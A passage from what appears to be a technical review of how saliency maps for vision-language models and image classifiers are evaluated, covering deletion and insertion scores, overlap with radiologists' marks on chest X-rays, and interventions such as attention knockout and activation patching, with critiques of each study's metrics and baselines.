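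Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout perform best under all three kinds of removal, and the differences between the two methods are well within the margin of error. HiResCAM, whose proof of faithfulness doesn't cover transformers, does worse than both.

Much of Grad-CAM's lead over ordinary attention rollout may come from explaining a chosen class. Grad-CAM scored 0.336, while rollout, which ignores the class, scored a much worse 0.413. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its score worsened to 0.475, behind rollout's. The comparison is rough because they also replaced the ReLU with absolute gradients for the averaged maps.

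The study had only 116 test scans, and the classifier was right on 57 per cent of them. Poolpol and colleagues' ranking may not hold for a stronger model, though they reasonably argue that a map should be faithful to a weak one too. In a model like LLaVA, attention masking would also have to start in the image encoder, before neighbouring tokens pick up the removed patch's content.

### Optimising a mask for a generated answer

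*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, by Xiaoying Xing and colleagues (March 2025), scores the model's original answer on damaged images, as Shen did for GLIMPSE. To find the tokens that depend on the image, it compares their probabilities with the photograph $I$ and with a fully blurred copy $\tilde I$:

$$\text{LLR}_t=\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t}, I, Q)-\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t},\tilde I, Q)$$

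Here $a_t$ is the token, $a_{<t}$ the answer so far and $Q$ the question. If blurring lowers the probability of "red" from 0.8 to 0.1, its log-likelihood ratio is $\log 8 \approx 2.1$. If "is" falls from 0.99 to 0.98, its ratio is about 0.01. The later pieces of a name like "Leonardo da Vinci" also hardly depend on the image once the model has written the beginning. The method keeps the tokens whose ratio is above a threshold and adds up their log-probabilities to get a single score $f$. It always leaves out the first token, whose probability often changes because that token sets the structure of the sentence.

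This selection made a modest difference. Using the whole answer instead lowered the insertion score from 0.811 to 0.784 on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that CLIP confuses. The score was almost unchanged on CV-Bench, a larger set of visual questions.

The heatmap itself comes from optimisation. A mask $M$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with its blurred version. With $I_M$ for the resulting image, the method searches for the mask that minimises

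$$f(I_M)-f(I_{1-M})+g(M)$$

The first term is low when blurring the selected regions makes the answer improbable. The second term, which the method subtracts, is high when those regions alone make the answer probable. The penalty $g$ keeps the selected regions small and smooth. Xing and colleagues adapted this approach from iGOS++, an earlier method for image classifiers. Their version takes about seven seconds per question.

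Some questions barely required the image. For LLaVA-1.5, blurring the whole image lowered the answer's probability by less than 30 per cent on a quarter of the MMVP questions. Before testing the maps, they therefore kept only questions for which the image clearly mattered to all three models, which left 35 per cent of MMVP, 47 per cent of MMStar and 34 per cent of CV-Bench. The filter makes sense, because there is no region to find if the model didn't need the image. But Grad-CAM still produces a heatmap for many such questions, and a user who hasn't run the blurring test can't tell that the heatmap means little.

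The table shows results for MMVP on two of the models. Scores run from 0 for the blurred image to 1 for the original. IIA is related to Integrated Gradients.

| Map | LLaVA-1.5 deletion | LLaVA-1.5 insertion | LLaVA-OneVision deletion | LLaVA-OneVision insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | 0.341 | 0.501 |
| Chefer and colleagues (2021) | 0.778 | 0.418 | 0.528 | 0.589 |
| IIA | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.576 | 0.551 |
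| Optimised mask | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.305 | 0.778 |

The optimised mask ranks first in every comparison, but it was optimised for nearly the same thing that deletion and insertion measure. The mask is chosen so that blurring the selected regions lowers the answer's probability and restoring them raises it. A fairer test would replace the removed pixels with a fill that was not used during optimisation.

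IIA provides more independent evidence because it doesn't optimise either score. On LLaVA-1.5 it still nearly matches the mask, which suggests that Grad-CAM misses important regions there. On LLaVA-OneVision, IIA drops to last on deletion, while Grad-CAM comes second on deletion and last on insertion. The paper doesn't specify which layer Grad-CAM used. If it was the last layer of the language model, the map may show activations that had no effect on the answer.

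Changing the baseline image also makes a large difference. Replacing the blurred image with a blank one lowers the mask's insertion score on MMVP from 0.811 to 0.644, and replacing it with random noise lowers the score to 0.696. The deletion score changes much less, from 0.366 to 0.407 with the blank image. Insertion starts from the baseline, so a larger change in its score is expected. Insertion scores are therefore incomplete unless the baseline is reported, and the same is true of SmoothGrad maps and their noise level.

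The optimised maps also differ from maps of where people look. For LLaVA-1.5, the rank correlation between the two was −0.20. Shen, by contrast, found that human heatmaps beat GLIMPSE on both removal and restoration. Both results may be right, since the models and questions differ. Or the optimiser may find a small set of pixels that changes the answer very effectively, rather than the whole region the model normally uses.

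Xing and colleagues conclude that the image encoder affects which image regions a model relies on much more than the size of its language model does. LLaVA-OneVision's insertion scores were similar with 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters (0.792, 0.778 and 0.754). A significance test gave p = 0.0008 for the encoder and p = 0.121 for language model size. These numbers only weakly support the conclusion, because two maps can get the same score while highlighting different regions, and a p-value of 0.121 doesn't show that there is no effect. The example heatmaps, which look alike across sizes, support it more directly.

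They also judged 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, recording whether each answer was correct and whether the highlighted region was one a person would expect. On questions about the whole scene, correct answers usually came with plausible regions. On spatial and reasoning questions, the models often highlighted the right region but answered wrongly. Cambrian, a model with four image encoders, counted well but often highlighted regions that made little sense to a person. LLaVA-OneVision highlighted more plausible regions than LLaVA-1.5 on most types of question but was not consistently more accurate. The judgments were subjective, and 100 questions spread over five types are too few to give precise rates. They do show that a model can answer wrongly when its map is plausible, even if the map method does well on deletion and insertion.

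### Searching for the best regions

Other methods search over image regions directly. A greedy search first tries every region alone and keeps the one that raises the answer's probability most. It then tries each remaining region together with the first, and continues until it has ranked them all. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this search takes about 4,000 model runs per explanation.

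Greedy search can miss regions that matter only in combination. A wheel and a set of handlebars might each support the answer "bicycle" weakly alone but strongly together. Gu and colleagues therefore look for a good starting set of regions. Their method TRACE samples many sets of a fixed size, keeps the best, and makes the regions in those sets more likely in the next round. A simpler method, CoPAIR, tries large blocks of the image alone and in pairs. Greedy search then ranks the remaining regions.

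For LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-CAM had an insertion score of 0.756 and iGOS++ had 0.788. Greedy search reached 0.915, and starting it with TRACE raised this only to 0.917, so nearly all of the gain comes from the search. Like the optimised mask, greedy search chooses regions by the same quantity the test measures. Its score is therefore most useful as a benchmark of how good a ranking can be, and LLaVA-CAM is far below it.

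The starting set mattered more for image classifiers, but the best choice depended on the network. CoPAIR gave the highest insertion score on correctly classified images for one version of CLIP. On ResNet-101, TRACE gave the highest insertion score and CoPAIR fell slightly behind plain greedy search. Compared with plain greedy search, TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. Gu and colleagues emphasise insertion, but someone who cared more about deletion would have preferred plain greedy search on ResNet-101.

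They also used TRACE to correct wrong answers by hiding part of the image. A single mask corrected LLaVA-1.5 in 288 of 300 cases, while LLaVA-CAM's rankings led to a correction in 205. This result is of practical interest, but it is weaker evidence about why the model went wrong. The search appears to select masks by how probable they make the correct answer, and a yes-or-no question has only one other answer.

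### Where rankings agree and where they reverse

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight image classifiers, one convolutional network and seven transformers of different designs, with the same 1,000 photographs. It used two related measures instead of deletion and insertion. One, faithfulness correlation, is calculated by changing random sets of pixels and measuring whether sets with higher map scores affect the output more. The average correlations were all close to zero, between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

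The settings probably explain much of this. Each set held 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a per cent, and there were only 20 sets per image. With so few sets, chance alone gives single-image correlations a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19}\approx 0.23$, and the observed standard deviation was 0.22 to 0.25. Nishankar and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to these standard settings.

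The other measure, faithfulness estimate, removes pixels in larger groups and was somewhat more informative. Grad-CAM scored best on ResNet-50 (0.229) but not on any transformer, and its score was negative on three of them. Plain gradients were best on four transformers and RISE on three. The differences between methods just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). The benchmark also takes absolute values of all maps before scoring them, so a pixel that counts against the class is treated as evidence for it. This may have hurt methods whose maps contain both positive and negative values.

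Rankings of the methods by how well their maps locate objects transferred only weakly between networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 between pairs. The correlation was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified form of attention. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the object's box on 98 per cent of images for ResNet-50 but on 55 per cent for EfficientViT-B2, compared with 61 per cent for a random point. Grad-CAM++ was unstable on the standard Vision Transformer, where tiny changes to the image sometimes transformed its map. Nishankar and colleagues trace this to the denominator in its weights, which can come close to zero when every token attends to every other. Smooth Grad-CAM++ has the same kind of denominator.

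In all of Gu and colleagues' tests on vision-language models, greedy search beat LLaVA-CAM by a wide margin on both deletion and insertion. The results for mask optimisation are less consistent. For LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, Xing and colleagues' adaptation of iGOS++ had nearly twice Grad-CAM's insertion score. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the original iGOS++ had slightly higher insertion scores than LLaVA-CAM on POPE and slightly lower ones on RePOPE, where the aim was to recover the correct answer after a mistake. The two studies used different versions of the methods, but their questions may also explain the difference. Xing and colleagues kept only questions that needed the image and rescaled the scores, whereas the yes-or-no answers in POPE and RePOPE can be fairly probable even when most of the image is missing.

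The ranking of the gradient methods is less settled. Grad-CAM did better than the method of Chefer and colleagues on both scores for LLaVA-1.5, but worse on insertion for LLaVA-OneVision. In Shen's tests on Qwen2.5-VL, Grad-CAM at the final layer did worse on both scores than a version of the Chefer method restricted to the last 12 layers. Someone choosing between the two for a new model would have to test both on that model, after deciding which layer to use and what to replace removed pixels with.

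## Comparing saliency maps with marked regions

The cheapest test of a saliency map needs no damaged images. Someone draws a box around the object in question, and the researcher measures how much of the map falls inside it. With $M$ for the area the map marks and $B$ for the box, the usual scores are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|M\cap B|}{|M|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|M\cap B|}{|B|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap B|}{|M\cup B|}$$

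IoU stands for intersection over union, which is what "overlap" means in most papers that report it. The hit rate is the share of images in which the map's brightest point lies inside the box.

These formulas have no term for the model itself, so they measure plausibility. If a classifier detects a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map highlights the drain and scores badly against a radiologist's outline of the lung. Overlap is evidence of faithfulness only if someone has shown that the model uses the marked region. Saliency-R1's reward relied on the same kind of overlap.

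*SurgXBench* measures how much of a heatmap's brightest area lies on the surgical instrument that the model predicted. In one frame, the surgical model SurgVLP matched the image to "grasper" with more confidence than CLIP or BLIP, but its map aligned poorly with the instrument. The paper concludes from such results that surgical models often rely on weak contextual cues. That may be true, but the maps could also be wrong. The benchmark uses Grad-CAM for some image encoders and gradient-weighted attention rollout for others, so when two models' maps differ, the cause may be the mapping method.

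### Early tests on chest X-rays

Much of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, because radiologists have marked thousands of them. Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on images of collapsed lungs and of pneumonia in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They scored each map by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the map ranks the pixels inside a mark above those outside it. They also scored the average of all the marks in the training and validation images, a map that depends on neither the model nor the patient.

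| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of all marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on the marks | 0.404 | 0.596 |

On pneumonia, the average mark beat every method except XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. Lungs are in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a map can overlap well with the marks yet contain no information about the individual patient or the model. But XRAI failed the weight-randomisation test on both sets of images. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad maps from a network with random weights overlapped the marked boxes better than maps from the trained network.

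Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend training a detection network when the aim is to locate disease, but such a network can't show what a separate classifier relied on.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, also compared saliency methods with radiologists. One group of radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a second group outlined them again to measure how closely the two groups agreed. Grad-CAM on the convolutional network DenseNet-121 did best of the seven methods, but on average its IoU was 26.6 per cent worse than the second group's and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent worse. Its IoU was 76.2 per cent worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1 per cent better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

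The network was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Yet Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 35.7 per cent of cases. The network may have used other cues, or Grad-CAM's grid may have been too coarse to pick out a thin tube that the network used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether poor overlap comes from the model or the map.

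Eye-tracking has the same limitation. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) compared saliency maps with the gaze of five radiologists. On one measure, the maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues see this as a sign that Grad-CAM could mimic a radiologist's attention, which is a different goal from describing the network.

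### Keeping only the boxes a model uses

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) test whether each model's answer depends on the region of the X-ray that experts had boxed. They start with 6,170 boxed findings from three X-ray collections and turn each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows evidence of pneumonia.

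The benchmark MedGround-Bench includes a question only if the model meets three conditions. It must answer the question correctly. It must change its answer when RadEdit, an image editor for X-rays, repaints the boxed area with the instruction "No pneumonia". It must also keep its original answer when RadEdit repaints everything outside the box, once with the same instruction and once with "No abnormality".

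Six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, two of them trained on medical data, went through this procedure. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once with step-by-step reasoning. Of the 74,040 resulting cases, 3,940 passed (1,880 direct answers and 2,060 with reasoning), or about one in ten of the correct answers. For the other correct answers, a comparison with the expert's box would have relied on an unconfirmed assumption.

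Failing the filter doesn't prove that a model ignored the box. Every question asks about a finding that is present, so a model that tends to answer "yes" gets many answers right and rarely changes them. Gemma3-4B answered 85 per cent of the direct questions from the ImaGenome collection correctly, but only 3 per cent of the questions passed the filter. An answer that depends on the heart's width relative to the chest may also fail, because some of that evidence lies outside the box.

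Passing depends on how realistic the edits are. If RadEdit leaves an odd texture where the pneumonia was, the model may answer "no" because of the texture. The background edits partly guard against this, since they often repaint a larger area without changing the answer. A stricter control would repaint the box but keep the finding.

Even a perfect edit would show only that something in the box is necessary for the answer. A box around a whole lung may contain one small shadow that determines the answer, and a faithful map would then mark only the shadow. Low recall on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence against a map. Low precision is stronger evidence, although the model may also use information outside the box.

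### A score that rewards marking everything

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods and their own, MedFocus. The table shows direct-answer results for MedFocus and six of the existing methods, as percentages averaged over the six models.

| Method | ImaGenome IoU | ImaGenome precision | VinDR-CXR IoU | VinDR-CXR precision | PadChest-GR IoU | PadChest-GR precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
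| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.2 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 33.8 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.2 | 13.6 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 44.0 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 50.4 | 10.1 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 33.8 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.6 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 33.0 | 41.0 |

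Gradient-weighted attention, a method from Chefer and colleagues, has a recall of 99.9 or 100 per cent on all three collections, and its precision equals its IoU. This happens when a method marks practically the whole image. The union of map and box is then the image itself, so IoU and precision both equal the share of the image that the box covers.

The first row therefore also serves as a baseline for a map that colours the whole image. None of the other ten existing methods beats this baseline on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR. Grad-CAM beats it only on VinDR-CXR, where the boxes cover less than 8 per cent of the image on average.

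The poor results are partly due to the score. If a box covers 40 per cent of an image and a map marks 10 per cent, all of it inside the box, the map's IoU is 0.25, while marking the whole image scores 0.40. Precision ranks the two correctly, at 1 and 0.40. Dividing each method's precision by the value in the first row shows roughly how much better than chance the method places its marks. For occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and measures the change in the output, the ratios are 1.5, 2.9 and 1.9. For Grad-CAM they are only 1.1, 1.5 and 1.1, so its maps contain a little information about the location of the evidence. Rollout's marks fall in the boxes less often than randomly placed marks would.

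Scores also depend on how heatmaps are converted to boxes. Xiong and colleagues keep the top 10 per cent of a map's non-zero pixels, group the ones that touch and draw a rectangle around each group. To check whether this threshold was unfair, they retuned it for three of the methods on each model, using the IoU on 144 separate PadChest-GR questions. Over all direct questions, Integrated Gradients rose from 13.2 to 26.4 per cent, occlusion from 20.4 to 25.8, and raw attention from 14.0 to 25.3. They note that these scores are still well below MedFocus's 37.9. But marking the whole image would score about 26.3, so tuning mostly enlarged the marked areas until the methods scored about the same as marking everything.

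The choice of layer may have had the same effect. The layer used for Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention was the one with the highest IoU on the same 144 questions, which favours a layer whose map covers the whole image. In an extra test on the medical model Lingshu-7B, the marked area strongly affected the score. Grad-CAM's precision on ImaGenome was 42 per cent, close to the 45 per cent average for the other models, but its recall was 11 per cent instead of 81, and its IoU fell from 34.5 to 8.9.

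### MedFocus and its advantages

MedFocus divides the X-ray into 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. It blacks out a rectangle around each region in turn, along with four pairs such as both lungs, and measures how much less probable the model's original answer becomes:

$$\Delta_c=\sum_t \max\big(0,\ \log p(y_t\mid x)-\log p(y_t\mid \tilde x_c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\tilde x_c$ is the image without region $c$, and $y_t$ is a token of the original answer. Each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens. MedFocus uses the region or pair with the largest drop as the explanation. If no drop is large enough, it returns the whole image, which is a fairly good fallback on a test scored by IoU.

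MedFocus had the highest IoU on all three collections, both for direct answers and for reasoning. But it suited the test well, because MedFocus and the benchmark's filter both look for large regions whose removal changes the answer. Its 11 regions also come from ImaGenome, whose boxes outline the same kinds of region. On VinDR-CXR, where the boxes are much smaller, its IoU was barely higher than occlusion's, and occlusion had higher precision.

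The competing methods that mask the image were at a disadvantage. Occlusion removed 8-by-8-pixel patches, which may be too small to hide a finding that fills half a lung. RISE used 64 random masks for an image of 784 such patches, while Petsiuk and colleagues used thousands.

The evaluation of MedFocus lacks a fixed-answer baseline, like the average mark in the study by Arun and colleagues. On ImaGenome, MedFocus selected the left lung in 75 per cent of direct cases and the right lung in 74 per cent, often both together. Always marking both lungs might score nearly as well without using the model.

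When MedFocus used RadEdit instead of black rectangles, its average IoU fell from 37.9 to 32.3 per cent. If its main advantage came from matching the benchmark's editing method, the score should have risen, so this result counts against the charge that MedFocus simply repeats the benchmark's own test. However, black rectangles again present the model with unfamiliar images. As a control, Xiong and colleagues blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere. The original answer kept a mean probability of 0.57, compared with 0.22 when they blacked out the selected region. This shows that the location matters, but the comparison is biased because MedFocus had selected the region that produced the largest drop.

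They also found that MedFocus needed its whole-image fallback less often when models reasoned step by step, and suggest that reasoning makes models engage more consistently with the anatomy. A simpler explanation is that the formula adds up the drops over all tokens and ignores any rises, so longer answers have more chances to reach the threshold of a fall to 75 per cent of the original probability. A one-word answer reaches it only if that word loses a quarter of its probability, while a 100-token answer needs an average loss of only 0.3 per cent per token.

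### Do larger models give better-placed maps?

Xiong and colleagues report that larger models within a family generally score higher with MedFocus. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 beat the smaller version in all six comparisons, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat the 3-billion-parameter version in only three of six. The filter runs separately for each model, so each had its own set of questions, sometimes as few as 30.

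Cedro and Chlebus tested the effect of model size in image classifiers, using five mapping methods and the same images for every model. One of their two scores is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the marked region, using as many pixels as the region contains. The largest model was significantly better in only 11 of 90 comparisons within model families. A smaller model did as well or better in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Most differences were small.

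If pixels were ranked at random, the share of top-ranked pixels in the marked region would equal the region's share of the image. The table compares Grad-CAM's scores with this baseline, leaving out one convolutional network that failed to converge on the first two datasets.

| Images | Random ranking | Convolutional networks | Two Vision Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID X-rays | 0.181 | 0.219–0.323 | 0.195 and 0.203 |
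| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.360–0.458 | 0.313 and 0.315 |
| Collapsed lungs | 0.014 | 0.009–0.024 | 0.009 and 0.016 |

Grad-CAM performs close to chance for the transformers on all three datasets. This fits the earlier diagnosis that these maps come from a point after the last attention step, where patch tokens no longer affect the output. Comparing the two transformers' Grad-CAM maps therefore does not show the effect of model size.

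On the collapsed lungs, no method scored above 0.033, although the models detected the condition fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.87. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may rely on cues outside the marked regions. They also note that such tiny regions make the score very sensitive to small errors, and that the marks may omit useful cues. Their largest model has 303 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to vision-language models with billions.

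### Plausible maps and wrong answers

MedGround-Bench excludes wrong answers because nobody knows where a correct map should point when the answer is wrong. But hospitals would like to use heatmaps to catch mistakes. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether an implausible map is a sign of an error. They trained DenseNet-121 and a Vision Transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

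On 520 findings from the second American hospital, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the outlined area 57.5 per cent of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1 per cent for the transformer, while radiologists achieved 88.8 per cent.

To detect errors without using outlines, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrates on the chest. They divided the share of the map inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. If the chest fills 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the map, the score is 1.5.

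This score barely separated correct alarms from false ones. For DenseNet-121, its AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's confidence did better, at 0.646 and 0.685. Among alarms with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi. An error detector fitted at the training hospital on both the maps and confidence therefore did worse in Hanoi than one without the maps.

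The chest is so large that a false alarm about the left lung can get a high score even if its map lies entirely on the right lung. A finer measure might work better, but it would require the location of the disease, which nobody has marked yet for a new patient. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of DenseNet-121's alarms were false. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps lowered this to 50.3 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered it to 42.1 per cent.

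## Comparing saliency maps with interventions inside the model

When a saliency map matches the marked regions poorly, the comparison can't show whether the problem is in the map or the model. Interventions inside the model can help because researchers can test a single token, layer or attention head without covering any part of the image. Most of this work concerns attention maps, and very little tests gradient maps such as Grad-CAM.

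### Knockout and patching

Attention knockout cuts chosen links between tokens. To find out whether LLaVA's answer position takes information directly from the image tokens that show a hydrant, one blocks those links and checks whether the answer changes. The block enters the attention formula as an extra term:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V$$

The matrix $M$ is $-\infty$ for every blocked link and 0 elsewhere, which sets the blocked weights to zero. The remaining weights must still add up to one, so they grow. If a token gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three others, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Knockout therefore also changes how much the token attends to the tokens that were not blocked.

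Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the clean run uses the original image, and the corrupted run adds enough random noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. A third run repeats the corrupted one but gives a single component its clean value back. With $\Delta$ for the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, the share of the damage that this component repairs is

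$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, corruption lowers $\Delta$ by 5 and patching the component restores 3 of that, or 60 per cent.

*V-SEAM* (2025) notes that the same method is also called causal tracing. *V-SEAM* edits objects, attributes or relations in the image instead of adding noise. Another option is to run the model on two ordinary photographs and copy activations from one run into the other. For example, if the model is asked "What animal is this?" about a photograph of a cat, and copying in the image tokens from a dog photograph changes the answer to "dog", the answer depends on those tokens. Both photographs are normal inputs, so the model operates more as it usually does than it would with noise.

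### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention weights explain a prediction began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: its gradient and the change in output when they left the word out. The weights did not correlate consistently with either measure, although the two measures agreed well with each other.

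Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights in trained models. They shuffled the weights, and they searched for weights that were as different as possible from the learned ones but left the prediction almost unchanged. They found many, and argued that if two very different heatmaps go with the same prediction, it is hard to claim that either one explains it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, called these two arguments consistency and exclusivity, and challenged their assumptions. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the earlier paper had not ruled out attention as an explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later extended the search for alternative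 weights from text classification to question answering and inference, but did not find different weights there, so the original finding may not hold for every task.

The exclusivity argument is the weaker of the two. Suppose two words have identical value vectors, and the model gives them attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the weights doesn't change the output, yet the model took most of its information from the first word. Finding other weights that give the same output therefore shows that the prediction didn't require the original weights, but it doesn't show that the model worked some other way.

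Consistency is harder to dismiss because leaving a word out is an intervention that measures a real effect. If a heatmap of attention weights disagrees with that effect, it is a poor guide to what would happen if the input changed. Many transformer methods also multiply attention by its gradient for this reason.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the natural assumption that a model's answer is more trustworthy when its attention heatmap is concentrated. They averaged the attention from answer tokens to image patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. To describe the shape of the resulting map, they measured its entropy, which is low when a few patches receive most of the attention, and counted the separate bright clusters beyond the first.

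Neither the number of extra clusters nor entropy was related to whether the answer was correct. On 3,090 questions, their correlations with correctness were 0.001 and −0.012, and both 95 per cent confidence intervals lay within ±0.05.

On POPE's object questions alone, the shape of the attention still separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.501 and 0.505 for each model. Testing these questions separately matters because the pooled result could hide opposite trends in different kinds of question. For example, scattered attention may be fine for "Is this a rainy day?" but a bad sign for "Is there a chair?".

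The finding concerns only how concentrated the attention is, not where it falls, so a map concentrated on the wrong object counts as sharp. It also doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, whose maps depend on gradients. Attention does contain some information about correctness, since a small network trained on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.725. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at one layer reached 0.956, but neither result helps someone looking at a heatmap.

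Mann and colleagues also masked the 30 per cent of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, which they take as evidence that attention is causally necessary. The paper reports random controls for its experiments on individual neurons, but no comparison with masking a random 30 per cent of patches. The drop may therefore come partly from losing that much of the image, regardless of which patches were masked.

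### A gradient map tested by replacing tokens

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* includes the missing control and also comes closest to testing a gradient map by intervention. The researchers asked the model whether an object was in the image and used Integrated Gradients to score how much each image token contributed to the answer "Yes". They then replaced the top-scoring tokens with a token averaged over 50,000 other images and checked whether the model could still identify the object.

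The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's initially correct identifications that became wrong. The open questions were ones such as "What is on the bed?"

| Tokens replaced | Image description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 random tokens | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 250 random tokens | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| 40 tokens with the highest Integrated Gradients scores | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
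| Object tokens (13 on average) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object tokens and their neighbours (33 on average) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |

The gradient map finds tokens that matter, since replacing 40 random tokens hardly made a difference. But it misses some, because replacing fewer tokens in and around the object had a larger effect. The yes-or-no column is the fairest test because the map explains the answer to that question, not the wording of a description.

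However, the experiment favours the object region, because the researchers kept only images in which hiding the object under noise made the model fail. They therefore knew in advance that the object's pixels were necessary. The sample also seems small. Although 4,318 images passed the filter, the percentages in the first two columns match fractions of 39 or 41, which suggests that only about 40 were tested. In a second model, LLaVA-Phi, the results for random tokens, gradient tokens and the object with its neighbours fell in the same order.

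The random rows suggest that the drop Mann and colleagues found does not depend only on the number of patches removed. Replacing 250 of LLaVA's 576 tokens at random, well over 30 per cent, changed none of the yes-or-no answers. This support is only indirect, because the questions and the way of removing patches were different.

### Useful information away from the object

In the table, adding the neighbouring tokens more than doubled the damage. Some of the information about an object therefore lies just outside it, where a person checking a heatmap might mistake a highlight for an error.

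Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, make a stronger claim about image encoders. They added noise to an image, restored one token at a time in one layer, and measured how much of CLIP's similarity score each token recovered. They compared this effect with the overlap between the token's patch and a box around the object named in the text. Over 100 samples, the correlation was only 0.062. For six larger models, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09 across models and types of corruption.

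These numbers are hard to interpret because overlap is measured as intersection over union, which penalises a small patch for not filling a large box. In one example, a token recovered 72 per cent of the lost similarity but had an overlap of 0.049. A patch entirely inside a box twenty times its size would have an overlap of 0.05, so this token may well be on the object. Pooling boxes of different sizes also weakens the correlation, because a patch inside a small box scores higher than one inside a large box, whatever its effect. Kumar S and colleagues do report influential tokens with no overlap, which is better evidence. Recording whether each patch was inside the box would have given a clearer result.

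Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) provide more controlled evidence in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked it, for example, what colour the square to the left of the middle one was. They trained a simple classifier to read an object's position from the tokens covering it. The same classifier also worked on empty background, where vertical strips of tokens encoded "left", "middle" or "right".

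To test whether the model used this information, they swapped the left and right tokens with tokens from a second image. They chose the second image so that each side kept the same colours and only the position information changed. Swapping only the tokens on the squares did not reliably change the answer. Swapping the squares together with their background strips made the model name the square on the opposite side.

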